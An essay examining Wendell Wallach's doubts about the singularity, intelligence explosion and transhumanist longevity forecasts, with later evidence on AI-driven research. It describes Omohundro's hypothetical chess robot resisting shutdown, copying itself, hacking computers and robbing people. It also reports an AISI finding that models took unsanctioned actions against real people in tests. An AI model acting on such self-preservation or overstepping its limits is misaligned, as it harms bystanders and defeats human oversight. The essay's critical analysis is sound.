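# Wendell Wallach on the technological singularity and transhumanist forecasts

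## Who is Wendell Wallach, and which claims does he doubt?

Wendell Wallach (born 1946) is an American ethicist who writes about the governance of new technologies, especially artificial intelligence. In the 1980s and 1990s he ran two computer consulting companies, whose clients included PepsiCo International and the State of Connecticut, according to *Wendell Wallach on the Singularity*, a notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He then moved to Yale University's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. There he chaired a working group on technology and ethics and taught what the institute describes as the first course anywhere on machine ethics, the study of how machines could take moral considerations into account when choosing actions.

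Wallach's best-known book, *Moral Machines* (2009), written with the philosopher Colin Allen, is also about machine ethics. They had modest decisions in mind, which he described in Carnegie Council's podcast *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024) as cases where any high-school student knows that situation X calls for action Y. Even these turned out to need more than rules and logic, and he and Allen devote much effort to what emotion, empathy and an understanding of other minds contribute to human moral choices. Wallach later became a senior adviser to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, and a fellow of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, where he co-directed a program on AI and equality, according to Carnegie Council's *Wendell Wallach*.

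Wallach knows the people whose forecasts he doubts. He spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in 2007 and commented on the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. He also held a research grant from the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The term covers several claims, and a person can accept one and reject another. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of the institute that convened the 2007 summit, distinguished these claims in his talk there.

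The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the idea that progress accelerates. According to Yudkowsky (2007), the core of this idea is that people expect about as much change as they have already lived through, but each advance supplies tools for the next, so the past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. A stronger version adds that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date future advances. An exponential quantity doubles at a fixed interval, without sudden jumps. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in twenty years and a millionfold in forty. Kurzweil, who speaks of a "law of accelerating returns" in Edge's *The Singularity*, expected the singularity before 2050, with people merging with their machines.

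At the summit Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, questioned whether progress is accelerating. He pointed out that the world economy had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year for a century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil answered that he was talking mainly about information technology, and that economic output is a bad measure of how much better products get. An Apple II with 48 kilobytes of memory cost $2,275 in 1977; thirty years later a vastly more capable iMac cost $1,149. This answers the objection to his curves but narrows his claim, since faster chips do not by themselves mean faster change in medicine or anything else.

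Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, found it hard to write about a future with greater-than-human minds, because people would be to those minds what ants are to people. He drew an analogy from physics, arguing that forecasters today cannot see past the arrival of such minds, just as an outside observer cannot see past the event horizon of a black hole. Yudkowsky thought that the different views of the singularity support one another but do not depend on one another. In its strongest form, though, Vinge's view is hard to reconcile with any detailed account of life after the singularity, including Kurzweil's.

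The mechanism most often proposed for a singularity is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965 in a passage that Slashdot's *Smarter-than-Human Intelligence & The Singularity Summit* (2007) reprints. He argued that a machine that far outdoes any person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that human intelligence would soon fall far behind. The result would be superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

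The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), broke the argument into premises, which makes it easier to see which one a critic rejects. The premises are that there will be human-level AI, that if there is, AI beyond any human will soon follow, and that if that happens, superintelligence will soon follow. Each premise includes the condition that no "defeater" intervenes, such as a catastrophe or a deliberate decision to stop. Forethought's more recent *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a feedback loop in AI software alone, one that also needs AI to improve chip technology, and one that needs AI to speed up chip production as well. The software loop would probably come first, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

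In *A Dangerous Master*, a talk at the Carnegie Council on the day his book of that name came out, Wallach (2015) described the singularity as a time when computers equal human intelligence and then, in an intelligence explosion, far exceed it. He said some people believe exponential innovation is leading to the singularity. He accepts the acceleration of innovation, "whether exponential or not", but doubts the intelligence explosion.

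Wallach's view of the unforeseeable future is closer to Vinge's than one might expect. In the 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, he said that today's technologies would change society so radically that most people cannot imagine what they would find if they came back in 20 or 30 years, though he added that it might not all happen so quickly. In his forecast, gene editing, automation and the other technologies he writes about bring about these changes by acting on each other and on a society that has not prepared for them, without any need for a superhuman mind.

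Kurzweil's idea of merged humans belongs to transhumanism, the movement that holds that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging. One of its chief hopes is radical life extension, which means lengthening human life by decades beyond its present maximum, or without limit. Some fear that superintelligence poses an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, uses nearly the same definition. The existential-risk community consists of the researchers, institutes and funders whose main concern is preventing such risks.

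### *A Dangerous Master*

Basic Books published Wallach's *A Dangerous Master* on June 2, 2015. AI is one of many technologies the book covers, along with genomics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, geoengineering and augmented reality. The Hastings Center's (2015) press release for the book also lists 3-D printing, surveillance and prenatal genetic diagnosis. The title comes from the Norwegian peace activist Christian Lous Lange, who said that technology is a good servant but a dangerous master.

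In the book, Wallach argues that technological development is slipping out of human control but that people can still do something about it. In the launch talk, he predicted that over the next 20 years new technologies would make possible a dramatic increase in economic and public-health crises, environmental damage and personal tragedies. He hoped that saying so would help prove him wrong. He reasons this way partly because complex systems fail in ways their designers do not foresee. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, three components failed at once. The engineers had planned for each failure but not for that combination, and to plan for it they would have had to examine countless others. He also argues that innovation outruns law and ethics, and that each technology brings its own hazards. He calls this outpouring of technology a "techstorm".

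His remedy depends on what he calls inflection points, stages in a technology's development at which society can still choose whether and how to go on. The idea answers a puzzle that David Collingridge posed in 1980. A technology is easiest to control early, when nobody knows what harm it will do, and by the time the harm shows, it is too entrenched to change. Wallach thinks there are windows between these two stages when a small change can lead to a very different outcome. His favorite example is the US Supreme Court's 2013 decision that nobody may patent human genes, made when patents reportedly covered 44 percent of them. He and the legal scholar Gary Marchant proposed "governance coordinating committees" to spot such windows. These small bodies would watch a field, look for gaps in oversight, and prefer industry standards and codes of conduct to new laws.

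Skepticism serves a purpose in this program. Wallach (2011) had already listed nine remedies, the first of which was to defuse the assumptions that drive innovation faster than people can manage it. If everyone believes a technology is coming regardless, nobody looks for the inflection points.

Reviewers mostly liked *A Dangerous Master*. Publishers Weekly called it a "thoughtful polemic", though it felt that the barn door "seems stuck open". A page for the book carries an endorsement from Vinge himself. The Ars Technica reviewer, quoted on a bookseller's page, compared Wallach's dystopias to *The Matrix* and *Gattaca* and judged that they belong to the real world, or soon could. Eleonore Pauwels, in *Surviving the Techstorm* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2016), thought the book read a little like science fiction, "maybe more fiction than science". She shared Wallach's worry about the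 pace of innovation but found his view of the transhumanism debate "unduly Manichean", and she noted that he never gives exact qualifications for the "accomplished elders" who are to lead his committees. Her remark about fiction is awkward for Wallach, who complains of hype but includes mindclones and designer babies among his own scenarios.

The book also dated quickly, at least on the surface. Don Howard, who taught it at Notre Dame, began his class notes, *Wendell Wallach. A Dangerous Master* (Howard, 2021), by asking students to see how much had changed in six years. ChatGPT was released the following year. When Sentient Publications offered to reissue the book, Wallach wondered whether it was still relevant. He concluded that the technologies had changed but the underlying issues had not, and that new chapters would make it too long. He wrote a new introduction and otherwise left the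 text largely as it was, so readers can still test his 2015 claims as he made them. In the new preface to *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2024) concedes that clean energy became cheap much faster than he had predicted, and that he had not fully covered the rise of digital wealth and the power of the people who own it.

### What exactly does he deny?

In the launch talk, Wallach called himself "your friendly skeptic." He explained that he is friendly to the engineering spirit that expects remarkable benefits from technology, but deeply skeptical that anyone knows enough about intelligence to build one equal to a human's, let alone one far beyond it.

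*Techno Sapiens?* (2015), an entry on a reading blog, reproduces pages 163 and 164 of the book, where Wallach takes the same attitude toward redesigned humans. He writes that transhumanists and their critics have accepted the same story, that science will soon permit the wholesale alteration of the human genome, mind and body. He replies that "there is nothing inevitable about the future course of humanity", even if extraordinary enhancements prove possible. He says time will tell whether the skeptics lack imagination or the dreamers have too much of it.

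A skeptic about superintelligence might deny that it is possible, that it is near or inevitable, or that it deserves the attention it gets. Wallach's words support some of these denials much more strongly than others.

He doubts Chalmers's first premise but does not claim to have refuted it. He comes closest to denying the possibility in Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a television interview, where he says only that "many of us even question whether it is achievable". His remark about how little anyone knows describes the state of research in 2015, so it may not hold as research advances. On page 163 he says that the victories of Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM machines that won at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy*, each exposed new layers of complexity on the way to full AI. This suggests that full AI is further off, but doesn't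 rule it out. In the interview he also doubts that engineers can put empathy, or an appreciation of other people's needs, into "essentially computational beings", but a machine could lack both and still out-think everyone.

In 2016, Wallach denied that superintelligence was near, calling it "a very distant prospect" and no immediate concern. He has been more guarded since. The 2024 preface mentions the debate over whether human-level AI has arrived or is close, without taking a side.

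Wallach has been most consistent in denying that the singularity is inevitable, and he has a separate argument for this. He told the Carnegie Council interviewer that people discuss superintelligence as if the world were going to jump straight to it. He expects stages in between, and at each one society can decide whether to go further. A decision to stop would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, so Wallach could accept all of Chalmers's premises and still deny that the singularity is inevitable.

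The argument works only if the stages last long enough for slow institutions to notice them and act. A fast intelligence explosion of the kind Good described would remove that time, so Wallach's faith in inflection points depends on his doubt about the explosion. The argument also requires somebody willing to stop. When the interviewer brought up the atom bomb, Wallach agreed that it is very hard to put the genie back in the bottle.

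Wallach seems to think the subject deserves attention. Some engineers argue that work on control and on value alignment (engineering AI systems to pursue goals in ways that respect human values) should start now, because by the time anyone knows whether superintelligence is achievable, it may be too late to ask whether it is manageable. Wallach applauded them, partly because the same work would help with nearer problems. The tone of the discussion irritates him, though. He was amazed at how often he had shared a page with a picture of the Terminator, and the preface refers to "speculative nightmares of existential risks". Yet he called the publicity a two-edged sword and admitted that it had helped people like him, who had long worked on the near-term problems of AI. They were suddenly getting a hearing, largely because Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had frightened the public about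 the long-term ones.

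## Why does he doubt that more computing power leads to superintelligence?

Wallach made his fullest case on this point in the commentary on Omohundro that he and Colin Allen wrote for the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*. In three pages, they disputed Omohundro's ideas that cheap computing power will bring human-level intelligence and that an intelligent machine will be ruthless unless somebody designs it with great care.

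### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2012), in *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, imagines a robot whose only goal is to win lots of chess games against good opponents. The robot is rational in the economist's sense, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome, here measured in chess wins, by its probability and adding up the results.

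Suppose the chess robot's owner tries to unplug it, which would end its chances of winning more games. If resisting would work nine times in ten and allow another thousand wins, it is worth an expected 900 wins, while giving in is worth none. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Omohundro's reasoning that the robot would protect itself even though nobody built self-protection into it. It would also resist an owner who wanted to add checkers to its goals, because playing checkers would leave less time for chess. It would try to improve its own code, copy itself, and break into other computers to use their processors. If it learned that money buys chess books and computing time, nothing in its goals would stop it from robbing people at cash machines.

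Omohundro's argument applies beyond chess. Almost any goal takes space, time, matter and energy, so he expects the same "drives" in machines with very different goals, unless their designers counteract them. Most people behave better than such machines would because they care about many things at once and because society punishes bad behavior.

Exact rationality takes too much computation to be practical. By Omohundro's formula, a machine with ten possible sensations and ten possible actions would need about 2 × 10^41 steps of computation to plan twenty moves ahead, so real systems have to approximate. As computing gets cheaper, Omohundro expects a natural progression from fixed responses to learning, then to deliberation, and eventually to systems that redesign themselves. He cites Kurzweil's forecast that if Moore's law holds (the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two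 years), machines with the computing power of a human brain will be cheap and everywhere within a few decades.

### Nobody knows how much a brain computes

Allen and Wallach first reply that nobody knows the computing power of a human brain. Neuroscientists have rough counts of neurons and rougher estimates of the connections between them, but they have barely begun to catalog the chemistry inside each cell. Their example is *C. elegans*, a roundworm (the commentary has "flatworm") with 302 neurons. Its genome encodes at least 80 potassium channels, 90 ion channels that respond to neurotransmitters, 50 peptide receptors and up to 1,000 other receptors whose purpose was unclear. Because a neuron is not a simple switch, nobody can work out how much the worm computes per second, let alone how much a person does.

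Kurzweil argues that even if his estimate for the brain is wrong by many orders of magnitude, exponential growth will soon make up the difference. The arithmetic, at least, supports him. If the brain computes a thousand times more than he thought, ten doublings would close the gap, since they multiply computing power by 1,024. That delays the forecast by ten years if power doubles every year and by twenty if it doubles every two. The worm example alone therefore does little to weaken the forecast.

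But this arithmetic only estimates when a computer will have the brain's raw power. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level intelligence also assumes that ability follows from power, which Allen and Wallach flatly deny. They write that intelligence depends on how the parts are arranged. IBM's Watson had enormous computing power but lacked "the basic adaptive intelligence of a squirrel". It could do many things that no squirrel can, but they point out that a tractor can too. Omohundro unintentionally gives another example when he notes that an iPad 2 was as powerful as the fastest computer of 1985, since that power did not make the iPad intelligent.

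Kurzweil's defence can fail in two ways. Perhaps the right arrangement is missing, in which case extra doublings won't help until somebody finds it, and hardware trends can't predict when that will happen. Or perhaps ability does rise with power, but by a fixed amount per doubling. A thousandfold increase in power then yields ten equal steps of improvement, and nobody knows whether ten steps are enough to reach human intelligence. Omohundro himself expects something like this. He writes that extra computing usually makes a bigger difference to less intelligent systems, because the first increments capture the gross structure of the environment and later ones add only nuances. Allen and Wallach could have used this against him but did not.

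Kurzweil answered the first worry by saying that the organization of all this hardware would lag only slightly behind the hardware. They found that blithe because he had no theory of how intelligence emerges. They also noted that Urs Hölzle, then a senior Google executive, had reported trouble keeping far smaller systems stable.

They also argue that without a direct relation between power and intelligence, any conjecture about what faster computers mean for AI is unfalsifiable. If a machine with the brain's supposed power turns out to be unintelligent, the forecaster can always raise the estimate and wait for ten more doublings. They make the same objection to Omohundro's claim that natural selection makes animals steadily more rational, asking how anyone would know whether today's squirrels are more rational than their ancestors. They add that even if squirrels maximize their utility in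 some environments, they don't do so on roads. The objection is fair to forecasts that keep being revised, but less fair to Kurzweil when he commits to dates, because his predictions can then be checked.

### Would an intelligent machine be ruthless?

Allen and Wallach were surprised to find the selfish utility-maximizer of twentieth-century economics "among the undead". They point out that evolution also favors cooperation. Even bacteria coordinate their behavior through chemical signals, and biologists have several models of how cooperation evolves in many species. Defection is always possible, but it is not inevitable. Many organisms also get by on simple rules of thumb, which a more cumbersome optimizer may not be able to exploit.

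This reply to Omohundro only partly succeeds. Omohundro agrees that people cooperate, cites research on how they came to do so, and wants to build a cooperative society of machines along the same lines, one that penalizes selfish systems. But he argues that cooperation does not arise automatically. Bacteria cooperate because generations of selection favored those that did, and a newly built chess robot has not gone through that selection.

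Their other objection is that Omohundro commits the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" by assuming that machines will do something because they can. The name comes from Yudkowsky, who is not a skeptic about superintelligence and has a chapter in the same volume. A superintelligence could presumably bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect that it will. The objection doesn't quite fit, because Omohundro does supply a motive, which is that grabbing resources helps the robot win at chess.

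More usefully, Allen and Wallach also doubt that such behavior would maximize the machine's expected utility. In the example of the robot and the plug, if the owner is likely to switch a well-behaved robot on again tomorrow, giving in might be worth 950 wins, while resisting is worth only 900. The rational robot would then let itself be unplugged. So the dispute is partly about these values, which depend on how strong the machine is. A weak robot that depends on its owner has good reason to behave. A robot that is nearly certain to win the struggle has much less, and because this is the case that worries Omohundro most, the objection does least to answer his main concern.

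They concede part of Omohundro's thesis, that "careful design is necessary if we are to have machines we can live with." But they expect the dangers to take a different form, and they want designers to start from the study of evolution and embodied moral agents instead of a theory of perfect rationality. They therefore disagree with Omohundro less than their tone suggests. They are most critical of the singularity hypothesis as a whole, saying its defenders fill each gap with another theory just as vague or as hard to verify.

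### Arguments that do not rest on hardware

Chalmers, whose premises opened this discussion, also expects an intelligence explosion, but his reasoning differs from Kurzweil's. He thinks that software is the biggest obstacle to AI and that hardware trends are a poor guide to when it will arrive. Without relying on an estimate of how much the brain computes, he argues that engineers could in principle emulate the brain because it is a physical system, and that if blind evolution produced intelligence, people should be able to as well.

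In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a chapter of the same Springer volume, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also grant that more hardware does not by itself produce machine intelligence. But they say it helps, because it makes brute-force methods faster and lets researchers try many more designs. Once a program is intelligent, its owners can also copy it and run the copies on as many machines as they can afford. Allen and Wallach's squirrel example does not rebut this argument, because if intelligence depends on finding the right arrangement, cheap computing may speed up the search.

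Chalmers needs a further claim to get from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion. This claim, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on this step in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. His conclusion is much like Wallach's, but he argues for it differently. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that their intelligence would then keep growing at an explosive rate.

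Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow to produce the intelligence explosion that these accounts describe. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, people would have two decades to react before it had grown a thousandfold. Most accounts therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling comes sooner than the last. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like that needs extraordinary evidence, and he recalls a famous 1960 model that fitted world population to a hyperbola and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

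He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. A single bottleneck can limit overall progress. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Chips face physical limits too, such as the heat they can bear and the size of an atom.

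Thorstad's last reason supports the squirrel argument with data. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, people applied exponentially more computing power, but performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Ability grows with computing power, but much more slowly. This is the second way Kurzweil's defence could fail, and the evidence suggests it is the more realistic one.

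Thorstad objects that the main support for Chalmers's thesis is a single comparison. Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than the average person, and he designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad argues that one observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, is little evidence of whether growth would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Turing's advantage was also not obviously one of intelligence, since some cleverer contemporaries could not have designed a computer.

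### From AlphaGo to late 2026

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. When Carnegie Council's interviewer asked Wallach whether the victory had crossed a threshold that concerned him as an ethicist, he said it had not. On a panel with Lee, he had remarked that the program and Lee were not playing the same game and had only the winning in common. AlphaGo had played or studied millions of games and Lee perhaps tens of thousands, so Wallach found it remarkable that Lee won even one. He credited deep learning with solving problems of perception that had troubled computer scientists for decades, but called it "a narrow form of learning".

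Wallach was right that AlphaGo needed far more practice than a person does. But this is weak support for his judgement in the same interview that superintelligence was a very distant prospect, because a program can find better moves than Lee Sedol's without finding them the way he does.

Ten years later, the judgement that superintelligence is "very distant" looks much worse, whether or not it is close. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. These proofs do not show that AI has a squirrel's ability to cope with the physical world. But the tractor joke no longer works, because people build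 a tractor for a job they already know how to do, and nobody knew how to prove these results.

Allen and Wallach's central claim, that raw power and intelligence have no direct relation, has held up better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. The companies measure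 loss on different data, so comparisons between them are rough. Anthropic also trained most of its 2026 models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations, which Kaplan credits to rapid progress in algorithms. These results support Allen and Wallach's view that how computing power is arranged matters a great deal.

They did not foresee how quickly people would improve the arrangement, or how much computing power would help them do it. Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many algorithmic improvements are useful only in large training runs. A trick that is nearly useless on a small model may save most of the cost of training a big one. Researchers also need computing power to find such tricks, because they have to test their ideas. Muehlhauser and Salamon gave hardware this role in 2012. More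 computing power doesn't produce intelligence by itself, but it lets researchers run the experiments that show how to use it.

AI now does some of that research itself, which tests Thorstad's doubts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic. According to Cotra's (2026) summary of the findings, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and automation is probably most of the reason the faster pace has continued. However, outsiders cannot check the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

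Cotra calculates how much researchers' own work must have sped up for the overall pace of progress to double. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their own work must have sped up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas get harder to find, she puts the necessary speed-up today at around ten times. Doubling the pace therefore takes a lot of extra effort, much as Thorstad would predict.

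It may also overstate what AI contributed. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, ten times the labor yields only about 3.5 times the progress. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reasons to expand that computing power too, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80 percent to less than half. Computing power therefore does limit progress, but companies can ease that limit by spending more on it.

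This evidence weakens Thorstad's case against a sustained explosion but does not refute it. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Thorstad's reply to Chalmers applies here too, since one year of acceleration does not show that many more will follow. But Turing worked at the start of the field, when progress should be easy, whereas the new acceleration came after seventy years of research, when progress should be getting harder. Evidence also comes from outside Anthropic. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, which it attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models are a change of method, so they support what Allen and Wallach said about arrangement, but they also undermine the reassurance the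 two drew from it.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI has fully designed its own successor and that such a development is "not inevitable", a view similar to Wallach's. It adds that this could happen sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

Apart from "very distant", the reply about cheesecake has weakened most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that models in its cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the tests. This is closer to what Omohundro predicted than to what Allen and Wallach expected. Omohundro's explanation may still be wrong, however, because a model that learned much of its behavior from human writing is very different from a robot that counts chess wins.

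## Why does he distrust transhumanist forecasts?

Wallach has heard many of these forecasts in person. In a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast, he recalled a transhumanist conference he had attended 23 years earlier. People there thought that within ten years tiny machines would travel through the bloodstream repairing bad cells and strands of DNA. They expected to live to 150, and they believed that one person already born would live forever. The machines were not developed within ten years, and it is too early to know whether anyone alive in 2001 will reach 150.

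Two years after the date he gave, Wallach was on the program of a similar meeting, the World Transhumanist Association's TransVision conference at Yale. *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA, June 27-29, Yale* (Hughes, 2003) lists a talk by him on how to build a robot that makes moral decisions. About 130 people came, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Some of the speakers were critics, including a health lawyer who was to argue against redesigning people genetically. Others were much bolder than the people Wallach remembered. An account on the Center's site describes Robert Bradbury advising anyone over 40 to look into having their head frozen, and saying that people could live 2,000 years once medicine had eliminated disease and 7,000 once life's other hazards were also removed.

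In *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach explains why such claims find an audience. In the passage reproduced in *Techno Sapiens?*, he thinks publicity inflated computer victories at chess and *Jeopardy* into signs that full AI was near. People also exaggerated the remarkable feat of a paraplegic man who steered his wheelchair by thought alone, treating it as proof that minds and machines would soon be fully integrated. Wallach blames the media, which learned that exaggeration draws viewers and that critics make them change the channel. He also blames an American faith in positive thinking that leads people to treat doubt as cynicism.

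The wheelchair is a good example because the basic feat was not new. A talk planned for Yale in 2003 was about quadriplegics who controlled a computer by thinking. Twelve years later, when Wallach's book came out, minds and machines were still far from merging. His explanation accounts for why people hear so many exaggerated forecasts, but it can't be used to tell which forecasts are wrong. Predictions of disaster also attract publicity.

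### Kurzweil's record

Critics can easily collect failed predictions and forget the successful ones, and Kurzweil complains that his critics do. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made in the 1990s. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as successes gives a score of 86 percent.

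Others have graded him much lower. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the same book's forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers rated 42 percent of them true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. For a separate group, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. Armstrong still called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster because many of the predictions were quite specific, but said he had "very poor self-assessment". The follow-up, *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), found that more than half of his predictions for 2019 were strongly wrong. Luu, in *futurist predictions*, put his accuracy at 7 percent.

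The scores differ so much partly because the predictions are loosely worded. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards, and he counted this as correct because music players and cameras are computers. He also predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he pointed to people who wore an iPod as a pin. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* makes the same complaint about his claim that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant only that they would fit in a pocket, the claim was already true when he made it in 2005.

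A reader who commented on Armstrong's post noticed that Kurzweil did well on software and badly on hardware and biology, a pattern that matters more here than his overall score. Several of his software predictions for 2019, such as machine translation in ordinary conversation, came true in the few years before that date. His medical predictions have done worse. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter about Kurzweil, reports that in 2009 he expected that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024, which does not seem to have happened. In 2024 he said that by 2029 diligent people would gain back a year of life expectancy for every year they lived, which is known as longevity escape velocity.

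Kurzweil expects medicine to catch up because biology has, in his view, become an information technology. He argues that medical progress used to depend on accidental discoveries. The cost of reading a letter of DNA halved every year after the Human Genome Project began in 1990, and scientists can design treatments on computers. As in his answer to Norvig, he doesn't apply his law to other technologies. For example, razors went from one blade to two to four, but he doesn't expect them to reach eight.

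Medicine is partly like DNA sequencing and partly like razors. Computers can suggest a drug against aging much faster than they used to, but somebody then has to give it to animals or people and wait to see how long they live. Better predictions would mean fewer wasted trials, which could save many years, but the animals and people in the remaining trials would not age any faster.

### Too few genes

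Wallach's other argument is that the body is more complicated than the forecasters assume. In the podcast, he said that the Human Genome Project expected to find 200,000 to 300,000 genes and found 20,000 to 25,000. His second figure is about right, but the first is much too high. Salzberg (2018), in *Open questions*, quotes the project's goal of locating "the estimated 100,000 human genes". *CHESS*, a paper on the human gene catalog, puts most estimates from the decade before 2001 between 50,000 and 100,000. Even a high count from 2000, mentioned in *Pseudogene-derived lncRNAs*, was only 120,000.

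The old estimate was also less reliable than it seemed. *The Gene Guessing Game* traces it partly to a simple division. The genome is about 3 billion letters long and an average gene about 30,000, so 100,000 genes would fit end to end. But genes took up only a third of the two chromosomes that researchers had sequenced by then, which lowers the estimate to about 35,000. Some early laboratory work had already suggested 20,000 to 40,000, and some scientists expected a count that low, so the result was less surprising than Wallach suggests.

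His mistake about how many genes people expected barely affects his argument, which depends on what genes do. Genes make proteins that interact in countless ways, so a change that improves one trait may also produce others that nobody wanted. Parents could avoid this if each trait had its own gene. Wallach concludes that they will not get "exactly the kid you wanted", or at least not any time soon. Pauwels, in her review of his book for Issues in Science and Technology, adds that editing tools can also cut the genome in the wrong place. She thinks calling them "molecular scissors" makes the process sound cleaner than it is.

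Wallach also said that only a few diseases are specific to one gene, but geneticists know of thousands, most of them rare. These diseases are the natural targets for gene editing because doctors know which gene to repair. His argument is therefore much stronger against designing a child's personality or intelligence than against curing an inherited illness.

Wallach's argument also has less force against embryo selection. A clinic that tests several embryos from the same couple can rank them using statistical links between genes and traits, without knowing what any of the proteins do. A few American companies already sell such rankings. Parents can choose only among the combinations that chance produces, so they cannot choose a child's exact traits, and selecting for one trait may also bring an unwanted one. But a small improvement in the odds might attract customers, and his argument does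 not rule that out.

He accepts that people will try to edit genes. He has heard of high-school students using the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and he guesses that laboratories have made many millions of edits. He is also delighted that DeepMind solved the protein-folding problem, which is to predict a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and he expects breakthroughs from it for the next few hundred years. This is progress with AI on the complexity he cites, although knowing a protein's shape is still far from knowing what a changed gene will do to a person over a lifetime.

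### What the mice show

At the Yale conference, the biologist Aubrey de Grey was to predict that in ten years scientists should be able to treble the remaining healthy life of a mouse in late middle age. This forecast is unusually easy to check. De Grey's current organization, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, is still working on a similar but smaller goal. Its *Robust Mouse Rejuvenation* defines success as adding at least 12 months to the mean and maximum lifespan of mice that normally live about 30 months, with treatment starting at 18 months. Mice of that age have about a year left, so the aim is to double their remaining lifespan.

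The foundation's first study ran from 2023 to 2025 and used 1,000 mice. The benefits of different treatments added up, but four treatments were not enough for full rejuvenation, according to Live Forever Club's *rejuvenating aging how levf aims to treat the root cause of disease*. A larger study should produce its main results around 2028 if funding continues. Lack of money may also help explain the delay since 2003, though the summary of de Grey's talk did not list funding as a condition.

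LEVF expects that success in mice would lead to a "war on aging", with far more money for adapting the treatments to dogs, primates and people. Kurzweil predicts that humans will reach escape velocity in 2029, one year after the foundation hopes to know whether its next combination works in mice. That leaves almost no time for human trials, so his date looks very unlikely even if de Grey is right about the biology.

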